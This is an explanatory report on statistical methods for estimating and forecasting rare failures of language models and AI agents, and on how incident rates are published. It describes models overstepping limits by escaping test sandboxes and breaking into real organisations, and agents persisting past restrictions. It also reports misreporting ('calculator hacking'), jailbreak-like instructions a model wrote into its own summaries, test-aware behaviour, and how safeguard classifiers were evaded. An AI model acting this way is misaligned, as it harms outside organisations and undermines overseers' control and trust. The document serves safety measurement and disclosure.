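Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, tried splitting on tiny models with one to four layers. They estimated how often a model ranks a particular token first for a randomly drawn input, an event with a probability between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. They moved through the model's internal signals rather than text. This required fitting a distribution to those signals, and a poor fit biases the estimate.

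The new method's ranking depended on how much weight each kind of error received. When overestimates and underestimates counted about equally, it beat the best earlier method on two of the three models and nearly tied it on the third. When underestimates counted for much more, the earlier method could do better because it tended to overestimate. A developer deciding whether to release a dangerous model might reasonably prefer a method that tends to overestimate.

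Parulekar and Liu also found that importance sampling over inputs often gave an estimate of exactly zero for the rarest events, because the search never found an input that triggered them. The rule of three does not apply to such a zero, because it assumes n fair trials of the original model, and a search that looked in the wrong places does not provide them.

The weighted ensemble is a form of splitting that also keeps less promising runs. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) start many responses from the original model and give them equal weights that add up to 1. At set checkpoints, they group the unfinished responses by how risky they look, then copy some and drop others so that each group has about the same number. The resulting responses in each group share its total weight equally.

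For example, suppose four of 100 unfinished responses look risky and have a combined weight of 0.04. After redistribution, there are 50 risky copies with a weight of 0.0008 each and 50 harmless ones with a weight of 0.0192 each. If five of the risky copies and none of the others end in failure, the estimated failure rate is 5 × 0.0008, or 0.4%. If each risky response had a 10% chance of failing, continuing the original four without copying them would have produced no failures about two thirds of the time.

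Liu and colleagues prove that the estimate is correct on average even if the grouping is useless, but a useless grouping makes individual estimates vary more. In their main test, they estimated how often a small story model continues a given opening with toxic text, which happened in about 13 of a million direct samples. The best grouping used the model's internal signals at first and a toxicity score later, and was about twice as efficient as direct sampling. Grouping by the toxicity score alone was 0.38 times as efficient as direct sampling, and random grouping was 0.18 times as efficient. Even with the best grouping, estimates from single runs of 14,336 samples had a standard deviation larger than the rate being estimated.

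Liu's group also implemented the steering method of Angell and colleagues in the same test, and it too was less efficient than direct sampling (about 0.6 times as efficient, judging by the spread of its estimates). The 10- to 20-fold savings therefore depend on the event and on how well the copy suits it.

One advantage of splitting is that analysts can reuse its samples if they later broaden the definition of a failure, because all the text comes from the original model. Liu and colleagues lowered their toxicity threshold after sampling, which raised the true rate from about 4 to 29 in 100,000. When they reused the old samples, the best weighted ensembles gave estimates within about 2% of the new rate. The steering method's estimate was 58% too low because its copy of the model had learned to produce only failures that met the old definition.

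### Undoing the safety training

When training has made a failure rare, reversing that training should make it common again. Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz built a method on this idea in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (October 2026). They trained Qwen3-8B, an open model, to write secure code. In one task, the model has to write a comparison of two secret codes that takes the same time whatever they contain. It fails if it writes an ordinary comparison, because an attacker could learn about the secret by timing the reply.

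To amplify the failure, they take the difference between the log-probabilities that the model assigned to each possible token before and after training, and add a multiple α of it to the earlier model:

log p_α = log p_before + α × (log p_before − log p_after) − constant.

The constant makes the probabilities add up to 1. An α of −1 gives the trained model, 0 gives the model before training, and a positive value gives an artificial model less safe than either.

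Next, they look for an α at which failures are common but the logarithm of the failure rate still rises in a roughly straight line. They find it by measuring how far the model's outputs have shifted at each α, which does not require labeling the failures.

Finally, they take about 1,000 samples at that α, count the failures and extrapolate back:

P(target) = P(amplified) × e^(slope × (α_target − α_amplified)).

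The slope comes from the failing samples, because their token probabilities show how quickly each one becomes more likely as α rises. In the example with the secret codes, 124 of 1,024 samples (12.1%) failed at α = 4.5. With a slope of 1.6 (an invented value), the trained model, 5.5 units away, would have a failure rate of about 1 in 55,000. A slope of 1.5 would give about 1 in 32,000, so a small error in the slope changes the estimate a lot over that distance.

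Reichherzer and colleagues compared 41 such estimates with direct counts of at least five failures each, and 37 were within a factor of three. The estimates used about 1,000 labelled samples per batch, while direct measurement can take hundreds of thousands.

In one of the misses, a model had to write a function that converts files from one format to another. It failed eight times in a direct check of 100,000 samples, or 1 in 12,500. The method estimated about 1 in 104,000, which is 0.12 times the observed rate. Chance in the direct count cannot explain the gap, because the lower end of the exact confidence interval for eight failures is 1 in 29,000.

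The training had taught the model to open files with a safe command instead of an unsafe one. All eight failing programs used the safe command but did not handle the error that a malicious file causes. Undoing the training mostly brought back failures of other kinds, and only one of the eight programs also appeared among the amplified failures. The method can extrapolate well when training has made one kind of failure rarer, but it has much less relevant data if the remaining failures are of a kind the training never addressed.

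Reichherzer and colleagues also had to stop the method from giving an estimate when more than half of the amplified samples fail. Without that limit, it would have overestimated two further rates by factors of 11 and 71. They added the limit after seeing the direct count for that task, so the 37 out of 41 result somewhat overstates how well the method works.

### Precise estimates that miss most failures

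Importance sampling has a similar weakness, and its error bars can hide it. Suppose a model can fail in two ways, with a probability of 2 in 100,000 for route A and 8 in 100,000 for route B. The less safe copy takes route A in 20% of samples but route B in only 1 in 100,000. (These figures are invented.)

In 1,000 samples from the copy, about 200 failures follow route A, each with a weight of 0.0001. There is a 99% chance that none follow route B, in which case the estimate is about 2 in 100,000 with a relative standard error of 6%, though the true rate is 10 in 100,000. In the remaining 1% of cases, a route B failure appears with a weight of 8, and the estimate jumps to about 80 times the true rate. The average over all possible sets of samples is correct, but almost every estimate is too low by a factor of five.

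In tests by Reichherzer and colleagues, importance sampling was far off on two failure rates. On an encryption task, a model failed 21 times in about 175,000 direct samples. Importance sampling from the amplified model estimated 1.3% of that rate, with an interval from 0.8% to 2% of it. None of the failing programs in the direct samples appeared among the amplified model's failures. On another task, one rare failure with a large weight pushed the estimate to 11 times the direct count. Extrapolation was more accurate in both cases, but it overestimated a third rate fivefold, while importance sampling overestimated it by 32%.

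The usual diagnostics do not help, because analysts calculate them from the failures they have already sampled. The effective sample size, a common diagnostic, falls when a few samples have most of the weight. In the invented example, all 200 weights are equal, so it would look perfect. Yang and colleagues warn that observed weights "cannot certify coverage of unobserved event paths". Making the copy even less safe can make this problem worse. When Reichherzer and colleagues amplified beyond their chosen point, a single program that had supplied 99% of an earlier estimate no longer appeared. As a result, one estimate was 283 times too low.

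Sampling directly from the original model partly guards against missing other routes to failure. If 10,000 samples contain no failures by those routes, the rule of three puts their combined rate at no more than 30 in 100,000. A developer could then report 2 in 100,000 for the route it can amplify and an upper limit of 30 in 100,000 for everything else. This is much less precise than reporting 2 in 100,000 with a 6% error, but it would be true in the invented example.

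### From short answers to day-long episodes

The published tests are far removed from the agent episodes that produced the 2026 incidents.

| Source | What counted as the event | Rarest rate with an independent check |
|---|---|---|
| Angell and colleagues | Harmful or misleading answer to a single question | About 1 in 10,000 |
| Yang and colleagues | Mostly a chosen token in a text of up to 50 tokens | About 1 in a billion |
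| Parulekar and Liu | A chosen token ranked first | About 1 in a billion |
| Liu and colleagues | Toxic story or harmful answer to a fixed prompt | About 1 in 80,000 |
| Reichherzer and colleagues | Insecure code in a short expression or function | A few in 100,000 |

The lowest rates estimated are for the simplest events, because researchers can check those. None of these tests involved an agent that uses tools. By contrast, Anthropic's research model spent about 50,000 tokens just deliberating over whether its internet connection was real.

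Long responses are a serious obstacle for importance sampling because the weight is a product with one factor per token. Suppose the logarithm of each factor varies independently with a standard deviation of 0.05, an invented figure that represents a small difference between the copy and the original. For responses of 100 tokens, 100 samples from the copy would be as informative as about 78 from the original. At 1,000 tokens, they would be as informative as about 8, and at 10,000 tokens, it would take about 70 billion samples from the copy to match one from the original. The practice machines' replies don't affect the weight, since they follow the same rules for both models, but an agent itself writes far more than 10,000 tokens in a day.

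A less safe copy is also dangerous to run. With the same open connection, it will attack real organisations more often than the original would, so developers can only use it where they are certain the network is sealed or simulated.

Combining the methods looks more practical for agents than applying any one of them to a whole episode. A developer could count how often ordinary episodes reach a risky decision, such as whether to scan addresses outside the exercise, and use a less safe copy of the model for only the next few hundred tokens. The original model would then take over, as in the method of Angell and colleagues. Using the less safe copy so briefly would keep the weights manageable. To restart an episode at the risky decision, the developer would need a snapshot of the practice machines from that moment, because a transcript records only the replies to commands the agent actually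 gave.

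## What does a rate from testing say about deployment?

The quickest way to forecast incidents in deployment is to multiply the rate from testing by the expected number of sessions. A session is one use of the released agent, the counterpart of an episode in testing. If testing found three incidents in 141,006 episodes, the forecast for 10 million sessions is about 213 incidents. Multiplying the ends of the exact interval by the same number of sessions gives a range of 44 to 622.

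That range is for the expected number of incidents. The actual number also varies by chance, and a prediction interval accounts for both this variation and the uncertainty in the rate. It can be calculated with the binomial test for comparing two model versions, treating deployment as the new version. The 95% prediction interval contains every future count that the test would not flag as surprisingly low or high, using a 2.5% threshold on each side.

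| Sessions | Expected incidents (95% interval) | 95% prediction interval | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.2 (0.04 to 0.6) | 0 to 2 | 19% |
| 141,006 | 3 (0.6 to 8.8) | 0 to 11 | 95% |
| 1 million | 21 (4.4 to 62) | 3 to 64 | Over 99.9% |
| 10 million | 213 (44 to 622) | 43 to 624 | Over 99.9% |

A repeat of the same campaign could easily have no incidents or as many as eleven. At 10 million sessions the two intervals are almost the same, because chance typically moves a count of 213 by only about 15 either way. Nearly all the uncertainty at that scale comes from not knowing the true rate.

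The last column gives the chance of at least one incident, calculated as 1 − e^(−rate × volume) at the observed rate. It passes 50% at about 32,600 sessions. The chance is very uncertain for small volumes. At 10,000 sessions, it ranges from 4% to 46% across the interval for the rate. The column also overstates the chance if incidents come in groups.

Live in the Future's *141,006 Test Sessions. 3 Escaped Agents* (2026), an article under a fictional byline, applies the rate of 1 in 47,002 to 1,000, 100,000 and 10 million sessions a day, which gives about 8, 777 and 77,655 "escapes" a year. The exact interval around the middle figure would be about 160 to 2,270. All three figures should be doubled to count affected sessions, because the three incidents took up six episodes. The article includes the main caveat, that the tests were adversarial and lacked normal safeguards. A rate a hundred times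 lower would reduce the 777 to about 8. Since nobody has measured the rate for ordinary tasks, the calculation illustrates the method but is not evidence about deployment.

### Breaking the rate down by situation

Multiplying by volume treats deployment as a larger copy of the test. A released agent meets a different mix of situations, though, and it runs behind safeguards that the test may have lacked. Its incident rate is a sum over situations:

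rate = Σ (share of sessions in the situation) × (rate of harmful attempts there) × (chance that safeguards do not stop an attempt).

The next table applies the formula to 10 million sessions. All the numbers are invented.

| Situation | Share of sessions | Rate of harmful attempts | Not stopped | Incidents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary task that the agent can complete | 98.99% | 1 in 10 million | 50% | 0.5 |
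| Task with no permitted solution, internet open | 1% | 1 in 10,000 | 30% | 3 |
| Hacking exercise, internet open | 0.01% | 1 in 100 | 20% | 2 |

The total is 5.5 incidents, or about 1 in 1.8 million sessions, compared with 213 from plain multiplication. The same formula applies to Anthropic's campaign, but the inputs differ because every episode was a hacking exercise and the product safeguards were off. Applying the campaign's rate to 10 million sessions assumes that every session will be a hacking exercise, that networks will be open as often as they were in the test, and that the product safeguards will be off.

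A hacking test supplies very few of the numbers in the table, and another million hacking exercises would improve only the estimate in the last row. If ordinary tasks led to harmful attempts at a rate of 1 in 100,000 instead of 1 in 10 million, the total would rise from 5.5 to about 55, and nine tenths of it would come from ordinary tasks, the row that looked safest. By the rule of three, showing directly that the ordinary rate is below 1 in 10 million would take about 30 million ordinary sessions without a harmful attempt.

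Developers can get the shares from usage logs, the rates of attempts from separate tests of each situation, and the last factor by running their safeguards on recorded attempts. The safeguards have to be tested on the kind of attempt that each situation produces, because a filter that stops 95% of clumsy attacks in a general test may stop far fewer attacks by an agent that has convinced itself they are allowed.

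### Testing the safeguards on real incidents

Anthropic ran two of its product safeguards on the three July incidents. One was the classifier from auto mode, a setting in its programming tool Claude Code. The classifier checks each proposed action before it runs and can deny it. It would have denied 66% of Mythos 5's actions, 55% of Opus 4.7's and 7% of the internal research model's. Anthropic concludes that auto mode would have caught the Mythos 5 and Opus 4.7 incidents but might not have prevented harm in the research model's incident.

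An agent keeps running after a denial and can try something else, so these percentages are not the chances of stopping an incident. But after three denials in a row, auto mode prompts the user for approval. If every action had the same independent chance of denial, that prompt would appear after an average of about 7 actions for Mythos 5, 11 for Opus 4.7 and 3,100 for the research model. Real denials probably cluster, which would lower the last figure. Even so, the gap between 55% and 7% matters much more than the gap between 66% and 55%.

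An agent's response to a block also matters. Anthropic restarted the models from blocked actions a limited number of times. Mythos 5 often tried a simple variation and was blocked again, while Opus 4.7 generally gave up its attack and went back to reconnaissance. The research model rarely continued after a block, but few of its actions would have been blocked. Anthropic suspects this is because its transcript looked unusually like a normal hacking exercise, which auto mode's classifier is instructed to allow.

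The other safeguard was the public models' classifiers, which react to the instructions of a hacking exercise. Anthropic tested whether they would also have reacted to the attacks themselves by scoring the actions without the instructions. Each classifier flagged more than 40% of turns in every transcript, many of them before the model had reached the internet, and one flag is enough to end a session. This is strong evidence that the classifiers would have caught these three incidents, but the exact 95% interval for a tally of three out of three runs from 29% to 100%. The incidents also all came from one partner's exercises, so they are weak evidence of how the classifiers would treat harm that arises in a different kind of task, such as accounting.

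Anthropic thinks the behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody tells Claude to carry out a cyberattack. This is plausible for break-ins, since all of them began with such an instruction. But Anthropic's simulations give some reason to doubt it for milder harm. The scenario in which Mythos 5 tried to leave its sandbox in 59% of runs used software engineering, data and operations tasks, not hacking exercises. The agent could complete those tasks only by probing or crossing the sandbox's boundary, so the 59% belongs in the second row of the table, and the missing number is how often customers set such tasks.

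### When deployment is riskier than the test

Safeguards and harmless tasks make deployment safer than a hacking test, but other differences, such as longer tasks, make it riskier. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes limited internal use of a model built to run by itself for very long periods. The model acted in unwanted ways that OpenAI's pre-release evaluations had not captured. Earlier models usually stopped when they met a restriction, but this one often kept trying and sometimes found a way around it. OpenAI paused access, built new evaluations from the failures and added monitoring of whole sessions before restoring access.

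Such failures belong to a situation that nobody had listed in the formula, so their forecast rate was in effect zero. A developer could add a row for "everything else", but its entries would be guesses. More capable models also attract new kinds of work, so the release itself can change the shares in the table.

Hostile users can also change how often each kind of request appears. If a request gets a harmful result once in a million random attempts, an attacker can look for a wording that works once in ten and then publish it. A wording that appeared in no test session may then appear in a large share of sessions a week after release.

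Models may also behave differently when they suspect they are being tested. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-5.2 judge whether transcripts of its own work came from a test or from real use. It classified 98.9% to 100% of the transcripts from each traditional evaluation as tests, compared with 5.4% of those from real use. The model's reasoning mentioned being evaluated in 27% of transcripts from one group of alignment tests and in 0.018% of those from real use.

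A test rate will underestimate the deployment rate if the model behaves better when it suspects it is being tested. The test rate can also be too high if agents are more reckless when they think nothing is real, as Anthropic's simulations suggested. An evaluator therefore needs to know how suspicion changes a model's behavior before treating a test rate as an upper or lower limit.

### Replaying real conversations

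Deployment simulation is designed to test a model on the mix of situations it will meet in deployment, without looking like a test. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* introduced the method in June 2026. The developer takes recent conversations with the current model, removes identifying details, cuts each conversation off after a randomly chosen user message and has the new model write the next response. AI graders then count misbehaviour in the responses. After release, the developer runs the same graders on real traffic and compares the results with the simulation's forecast.

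OpenAI tried this on about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases in the GPT-5 series, dated August 2025 to March 2026. Graders looked for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as lying about tools or producing forbidden sexual content. GPT-5.2 labelled 5.1% of the simulated conversations as tests, close to the 5.4% for real ones.

In its best-known result, deployment simulation correctly predicted the direction of change in 12 of 13 cases (92%), all of which had changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The exact interval for 12 out of 13 is 64% to 99.8%, and it should probably be wider because the cases share models and graders. A standard set of difficult prompts got 7 of the 13 right. Across all tracked categories, deployment simulation was right 84% of the time.

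The median error in the forecast rates was a factor of 1.5, so a forecast of 10 per 100,000 would typically go with a real rate of about 7 or 15. The largest error for GPT-5.4 was a factor of 21, for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a browser tool to do arithmetic but presents this as a search. The forecast was 1.7 per 100,000 responses and the real rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues traced most of the large errors to differences between the simulated software environment and the real one. They calculate that without those differences, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

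A harder comparison is with the naive forecast that each rate will stay the same as the previous model's. For GPT-5.4, deployment simulation came closer to the real rate in 11 of 20 categories, but its average score was no better, so the results did not support OpenAI's preregistered hypothesis that it would beat the naive forecast. It came closer in 8 of the 11 categories that changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and in only 3 of the other 9. Large changes matter most for a release decision, but the developer can't tell which categories changed until after the release. OpenAI fixed the GPT-5.4 forecast before looking at the real rates, but the forecast included an update to the method made after the model was public, so it was not strictly a prediction made before release.

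Agents are harder to simulate than chatbots because their next step depends on files, websites and the results of earlier commands. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm the developer wants to forecast. OpenAI took about 120,000 sessions of its staff's coding agents and had another model simulate the tools' replies. Without extra help for the simulator, an AI judge mistook the simulated sessions for real ones only 11.6% of the time. OpenAI then gave the simulator the original session, a copy of the code from that moment, a database of past replies and read-only access to network services. The rate rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected if the judge could not tell the difference.

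OpenAI says the method can't be expected to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. Incidents in the invented product from the earlier table, at one in 1.8 million sessions, would be nine times too rare. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations would have about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million. The method therefore works well for common misbehaviour but poorly for break-ins at outside companies, unless these are far more frequent in deployment than expected.

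Outsiders don't have OpenAI's logs, but they can replay public conversations. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, used 100,000 conversations from WildChat, which volunteers shared in 2023 and 2024. Their forecasts were within a factor of about three of the real rates on average, which is surprisingly good for such old data. But in the six categories most closely related to agents, the errors were about 37 times larger than in the rest. Short chats from 2023 contain almost no situations where an agent gets stuck while it has open network access.

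### Extrapolating from the worst queries

A sample can contain evidence about behaviour too rare to appear in it. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) start from the fact that some queries are much more likely than others to cause a failure. They define a query's elicitation probability as the chance that it produces the behaviour. The sampling methods for fixed prompts described earlier estimate this probability for a single query. Jones and colleagues instead forecast the highest elicitation probability to expect when users send far more queries than the developer tested.

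They turn each probability p into a score, −ln(−ln p), which rises as p does. Extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record floods and similar extremes, suggests that for many distributions the highest scores grow in a straight line with the logarithm of the number of queries n:

highest score ≈ c + d × ln n.

The developer fits c and d to the ten highest scores in the test, then reads the line's value at the volume expected in deployment.

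Suppose that the worst query in 100 typically has an elicitation probability of 10^(−6), and the worst in 1,000 has 10^(−4) (both figures are invented). The size of the exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. If the straight line continues, it shrinks by another third with each further tenfold increase in queries, to 2.67 for 10,000 and 1.78 for 100,000. The worst query in 100,000 would then cause a failure about once in 60 attempts, compared with once in 10,000 for the worst of the 1,000 queries in the test.

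The chance of at least one failure follows from all the queries together:

P(at least one) = 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ).

When every query has the same small probability, this simplifies to the earlier formula, 1 − e^(−rate × volume). When the probabilities differ, a few queries may account for most of the risk. One query that fails once in 60 attempts adds about as much risk as 17,000 queries that each fail once in a million attempts.

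Jones and colleagues tested the method mainly on requests for instructions to make dangerous substances, using Claude models from 2024. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all test sizes from 100 to 1,000 queries, 72% were that close, and the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. A few very bad forecasts must account for much of that average. For a release decision, a forecast that is too low is usually more harmful than one that is too high. The method's forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

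The method assumes that test queries and deployment queries come from the same source, so it extrapolates to more queries but not to new situations. Jones and colleagues say that they did not study what happens when the sources differ, and that attackers may adapt their queries to the model. They also checked forecasts only for volumes up to a thousand times larger than the test, so forecasts beyond that assume that the straight line continues.

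The main obstacle to using this method for agents is measuring the probabilities. Most of the experiments used the probability of one fixed sentence or of a multiple-choice answer, which can be computed directly from the model. An agent's break-in has no fixed wording, so a developer would have to repeat each task many times to estimate its probability. Running each of 1,000 tasks 100 times would take 100,000 episodes, almost as many as in Anthropic's July campaign, and most tasks with a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 would still show no failures. The method might work better for an intermediate step that is more common than the harm itself, such as scanning addresses outside the exercise.

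### What a clean record can prove

Software engineers worked out the limits of direct testing decades before AI agents existed. Take a campaign of n episodes without an incident and a uniform prior. The chance that the next m episodes will also be clean is

(n + 1) / (n + m + 1).

If m equals n, this probability is almost exactly one half, so a developer with 141,006 clean episodes could give only even odds that the next 141,006 would all be clean. Its chance of getting 10 million clean sessions would be 1.4%.

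Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached the same result for hours of operation. After a system has run for any period without a failure, an observer with no prior knowledge should give a 50% chance that it will run at least that long again before failing. The figure depends on the prior used to represent having no knowledge, and a Jeffreys prior would raise it to 71%. That makes little difference to their argument, which concerned aircraft systems that should have fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. An observer would have to see a billion hours without a failure, or about 114,000 years, before giving even odds of another billion.

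Finding and repairing faults does not avoid the problem. Littlewood and Strigini give data from the testing of a command and control system. After 40 failures and repairs, the estimated average time to the next failure was 289 units, and testing had already taken 22 times that long. After 130 failures, the estimate had risen to 1,054 units, and testing had taken 70 times that long. Testing tends to reveal the most frequent faults first, so later faults take longer to find and repairing each one removes a smaller share of the risk. If agents follow the same pattern, closing the open connections behind the 2026 break-ins will leave rarer and more varied causes, and a test of a given size will find fewer of them.

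Work on self-driving cars made this limit widely known. American drivers cause 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. According to *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*, researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, calculated that self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show at the 95% level that they were at least as safe. The rule of three gives the same figure, since 3 divided by 1.09 per 100 million is about 275 million. The original report, Kalra and Paddock's *Driving to Safety*, concluded that test fleets would need tens or even hundreds of years to drive enough miles, so test-driving alone could not establish safety before release. *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016), a RAND commentary, added that it might be impossible to measure safety accurately until very many of the cars were on the road.

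AI agents can accumulate experience much faster than cars. A popular agent may complete 275 million sessions within months, and a developer can run many test episodes at once. *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2011) noted that fast computers had made very extensive simulated testing possible for other software too. The main doubt then becomes whether the test setup and the check that decides if a test was passed can be trusted, rather than whether there are enough tests. For agents, the doubt is whether the episodes resemble deployment and whether a monitor would have noticed an incident.

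The calculation for cars also assumes that the system and its use stay the same. In a December 2025 message quoted in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (Jones, 2025), Strigini defended the calculation on the condition of "invariance in a system and the way it is used". AI developers replace their models every few months and customers keep finding new uses for them, so an agent may never run 275 million sessions under the same conditions.

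### Starting from a limited belief

Littlewood and Strigini argue that high confidence after a feasible amount of testing requires a strong prior belief based on other evidence. Conservative Bayesian inference, which Bishop, Littlewood and colleagues described in 2011, uses such a belief without requiring a complete prior. The assessor makes one limited statement about the rate, and the calculation uses whichever prior consistent with that statement gives the least favourable answer.

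Suppose that, before testing, an assessor is 90% confident that the incident rate is no higher than 1 in a million, and wants to show that it is no higher than 1 in 100,000. The least favourable prior puts the whole 90% at exactly 1 in a million and the other 10% just above 1 in 100,000, where a dangerous agent has the best chance of passing the test by luck. After n clean episodes, the assessor's confidence in the claim is at least

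θ × e^(−εn) / [θ × e^(−εn) + (1 − θ) × e^(−bn)],

where θ is 90%, ε is 1 in a million and b is 1 in 100,000. With 141,006 clean episodes, this gives 97%. Reaching 95% would take about 83,000 episodes, compared with 300,000 by the rule of three. If the assessor had been only 50% confident at the start, it would take 327,000. The method rewards prior evidence but gives no discount to someone who has little.

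It also shows how an assessor can get better than even odds of another n clean episodes. Suppose the assessor gives a 50% chance that the incident is impossible and assumes nothing about its rate if it is possible. Even under the least favourable prior, a clean campaign of any size then has at least an 83% chance of being followed by another clean one of the same size. But after 141,006 clean episodes, the guaranteed chance that the next 10 million sessions will be clean is only 52%, so the campaign has added little to the 50% the assessor started with.

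The conclusion therefore depends heavily on the evidence for the initial belief. Littlewood and Strigini suggest that good development practice is better evidence that a fault is absent than that failures occur below a particular rate. If an agent runs on a machine with no physical connection to any network, an assessor might be able to justify a high probability that the agent cannot break into outside systems. Software isolation deserves less confidence because OpenAI's models escaped it through an unknown vulnerability, and no training method yet justifies saying that a model with an open connection could never misuse it.

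A developer could instead cite its record. If a method has met the required standard in each of its n previous uses, and the assessor starts with a uniform prior on its success rate, the chance that the next use will succeed is (n + 1) / (n + 2). Five satisfactory releases would give a probability of 6/7, or 86%, which is below the 90% in the example. Even 86% is justified only if the new model resembles the old ones, each earlier release met the standard, and somebody would have noticed a failure.

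## What should a published incident rate state?

To check a company's forecast of future incidents, outsiders need the counts, denominators and search results behind it. Developers disclosed several incidents in the autumn of 2026, but most of the disclosures described single events, from which readers can rarely calculate a rate.

### Current reports

OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* on September 16, 2026, with six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) explains that any employee may flag a case, which the safety and alignment teams then put on one of three tracks. OpenAI promises to publish cases that are ready for disclosure within six business days and those that need a minor investigation within 12, while complex cases take longer. The tracks therefore sort cases by how much work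 remains, not by severity. One of the six reports includes a count. A model from the Astra family, unreleased at the time, wrote jailbreak-like instructions into 27 summaries of its own work, including directions to ignore developer messages. Without the number of summaries OpenAI checked, readers can't calculate an interval or tell whether 27 means one in a hundred or one in ten million.

A published rate should also state whether it dates incidents by when they happened or when they were noticed. OpenAI describes the six cases as behaviour it observed in the last six months, but Fried and Sabin date the earliest incident to October, about eleven months before publication. Both can be right if OpenAI noticed the incident long after it happened. Late discoveries make the most recent months look safer than they were.

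METR has the most developed severity scale. Its catalogue of 44 incidents sorts overreach and deception into tiers by the oversight that would have been needed to catch or stop the agent. The highest tier covers agents that resist an active investigation or an attempt to shut them down. Claude Opus 4.7 then scores each incident within its tier, including seven from Opus 4.7's own system card (the document a developer publishes about a new model). In five incidents, the agent took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review. METR explains how it found the cases: 18 in its own tests, 24 by having an AI agent search public documents, and two from anonymous companies. It gives no denominator or interval, and a single denominator would mean little because the sources are so different.

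Anthropic plans to publish regularly on its models' behaviour, "with clear criteria for what we report and when we report it". Its disclosures so far give denominators and describe the search, including the part that failed, but they don't give an interval for the number of break-ins. For severity, Anthropic rated three of the incidents on several behaviours, using a colour scale from red to green, and it calls these ratings subjective.

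Organisations that agents attack also publish reports. Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* describes three events in October 2026, during an alignment evaluation involving an outside company, Trajectory Labs. Agents probed Epoch AI's site and impersonated staff, but accessed no private data. The summary gives no denominator, search method, severity grade or interval. A victim could hardly supply the denominator, because it can't count the agents that never reached it.

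Outside investigators face the same limit. In *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net*, Cable, Chiu and colleagues (2026) studied the public records of a service that checks web addresses for threats. They found about 30,000 scans that may have come from AI agents, and three attempts to hack providers of public data. None of the attempts appears to have succeeded, but the records are incomplete, and an attempt may have succeeded by another route. The number of scans is also a poor guide to the number of episodes, because one agent can request many scans.

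### Legal duties

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI and California's SB 53 both require reports of individual incidents, but neither requires a rate. The EU code asks for the dates, the harm, the chain of events, the model involved and the root cause. It also asks for related patterns found through monitoring, such as aggregate data on near misses, which is the closest it comes to asking for a rate. Companies that follow the code also estimate the probability of serious harm. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers both sets of rules, includes such estimates for hacking and loss of control, but a company can make these estimates without publishing any counts of episodes.

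SB 53, as signed in September 2025, gives developers of the most advanced models 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services. The report contains the date, the reason the event qualifies, a short description and whether it involved internal use of the model. Three of the law's four kinds of critical incident involve death, injury or a catastrophe. The fourth involves a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that raises the risk of catastrophe. Anthropic's July break-ins would probably not qualify. From 2027, the office must publish a yearly summary of the reports it receives. The summary could include counts but not rates, because developers don't have to report how many episodes they ran.

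*The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026), by OpenAI's head of global affairs, sets out further duties that the company wants. Developers would have to promptly notify any organisation whose security their models get around during development or testing, if the models materially access, alter or destroy protected systems or confidential information. This requirement would have covered the attack on Hugging Face. Lehane also supports federal reporting of other serious incidents, though OpenAI is still working out which ones.

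The questions in voluntary schemes are broader. In OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, companies say whether they use incident reports and quantitative measures of risk. One company mentions the frequency of flagged outputs and refers readers to system cards and research papers for some of the details. That frequency would depend on the monitor's false alarms as much as on the model.

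### A form for reporting a rate

The form below lists the information a reader needs to recalculate a rate or to decide that it does not apply. The right-hand column contains the entries for Anthropic's July count, with "blank" where the information is missing from the public record.

| Item | What to state | Anthropic's July count |
|---|---|---|
| Definition | The event, the severity threshold, and when evaluators fixed them | A model reached the internet from a test, or while interacting with one, and entered a real organisation's systems without authorisation. OpenAI's disclosure prompted the search. |
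| Units | Incidents, affected episodes, all episodes, and how long episodes last | 3 incidents, 6 affected episodes, 141,006 episodes. Affected episodes took roughly 10 to 34 hours. Length of the others: blank. |
| Exposed episodes | Episodes in which the incident was possible, and how staff checked | Blank. At least 6 and at most 141,006. |
| Models and tasks | Incidents and episodes for each | Affected: 4 with Opus 4.7, 1 with Mythos 5, 1 with an internal research model, in three exercises. Episodes for each model and exercise: blank. |
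| Linked incidents | Shared causes and the size of each group | One partner, one misunderstanding about internet access, groups of 4, 1 and 1. |
| Coverage | Share of episodes searched, and what the search left out | The search missed a set of transcripts with internet access. Size of that set: blank. |
| Sensitivity | Share of known or planted incidents that the search found | Blank. |
| Interval | The range and the method | Not published. The exact 95% interval for three incidents is 1 in 228,000 to 1 in 16,000. |
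| Assumptions | Whatever the interval takes for granted | The three incidents were independent, and the search found every incident in the 141,006 episodes. |
| Unsuitable uses | Conclusions that the data cannot support | Forecasting ordinary use, ranking models or companies, or predicting a campaign with different network access. |

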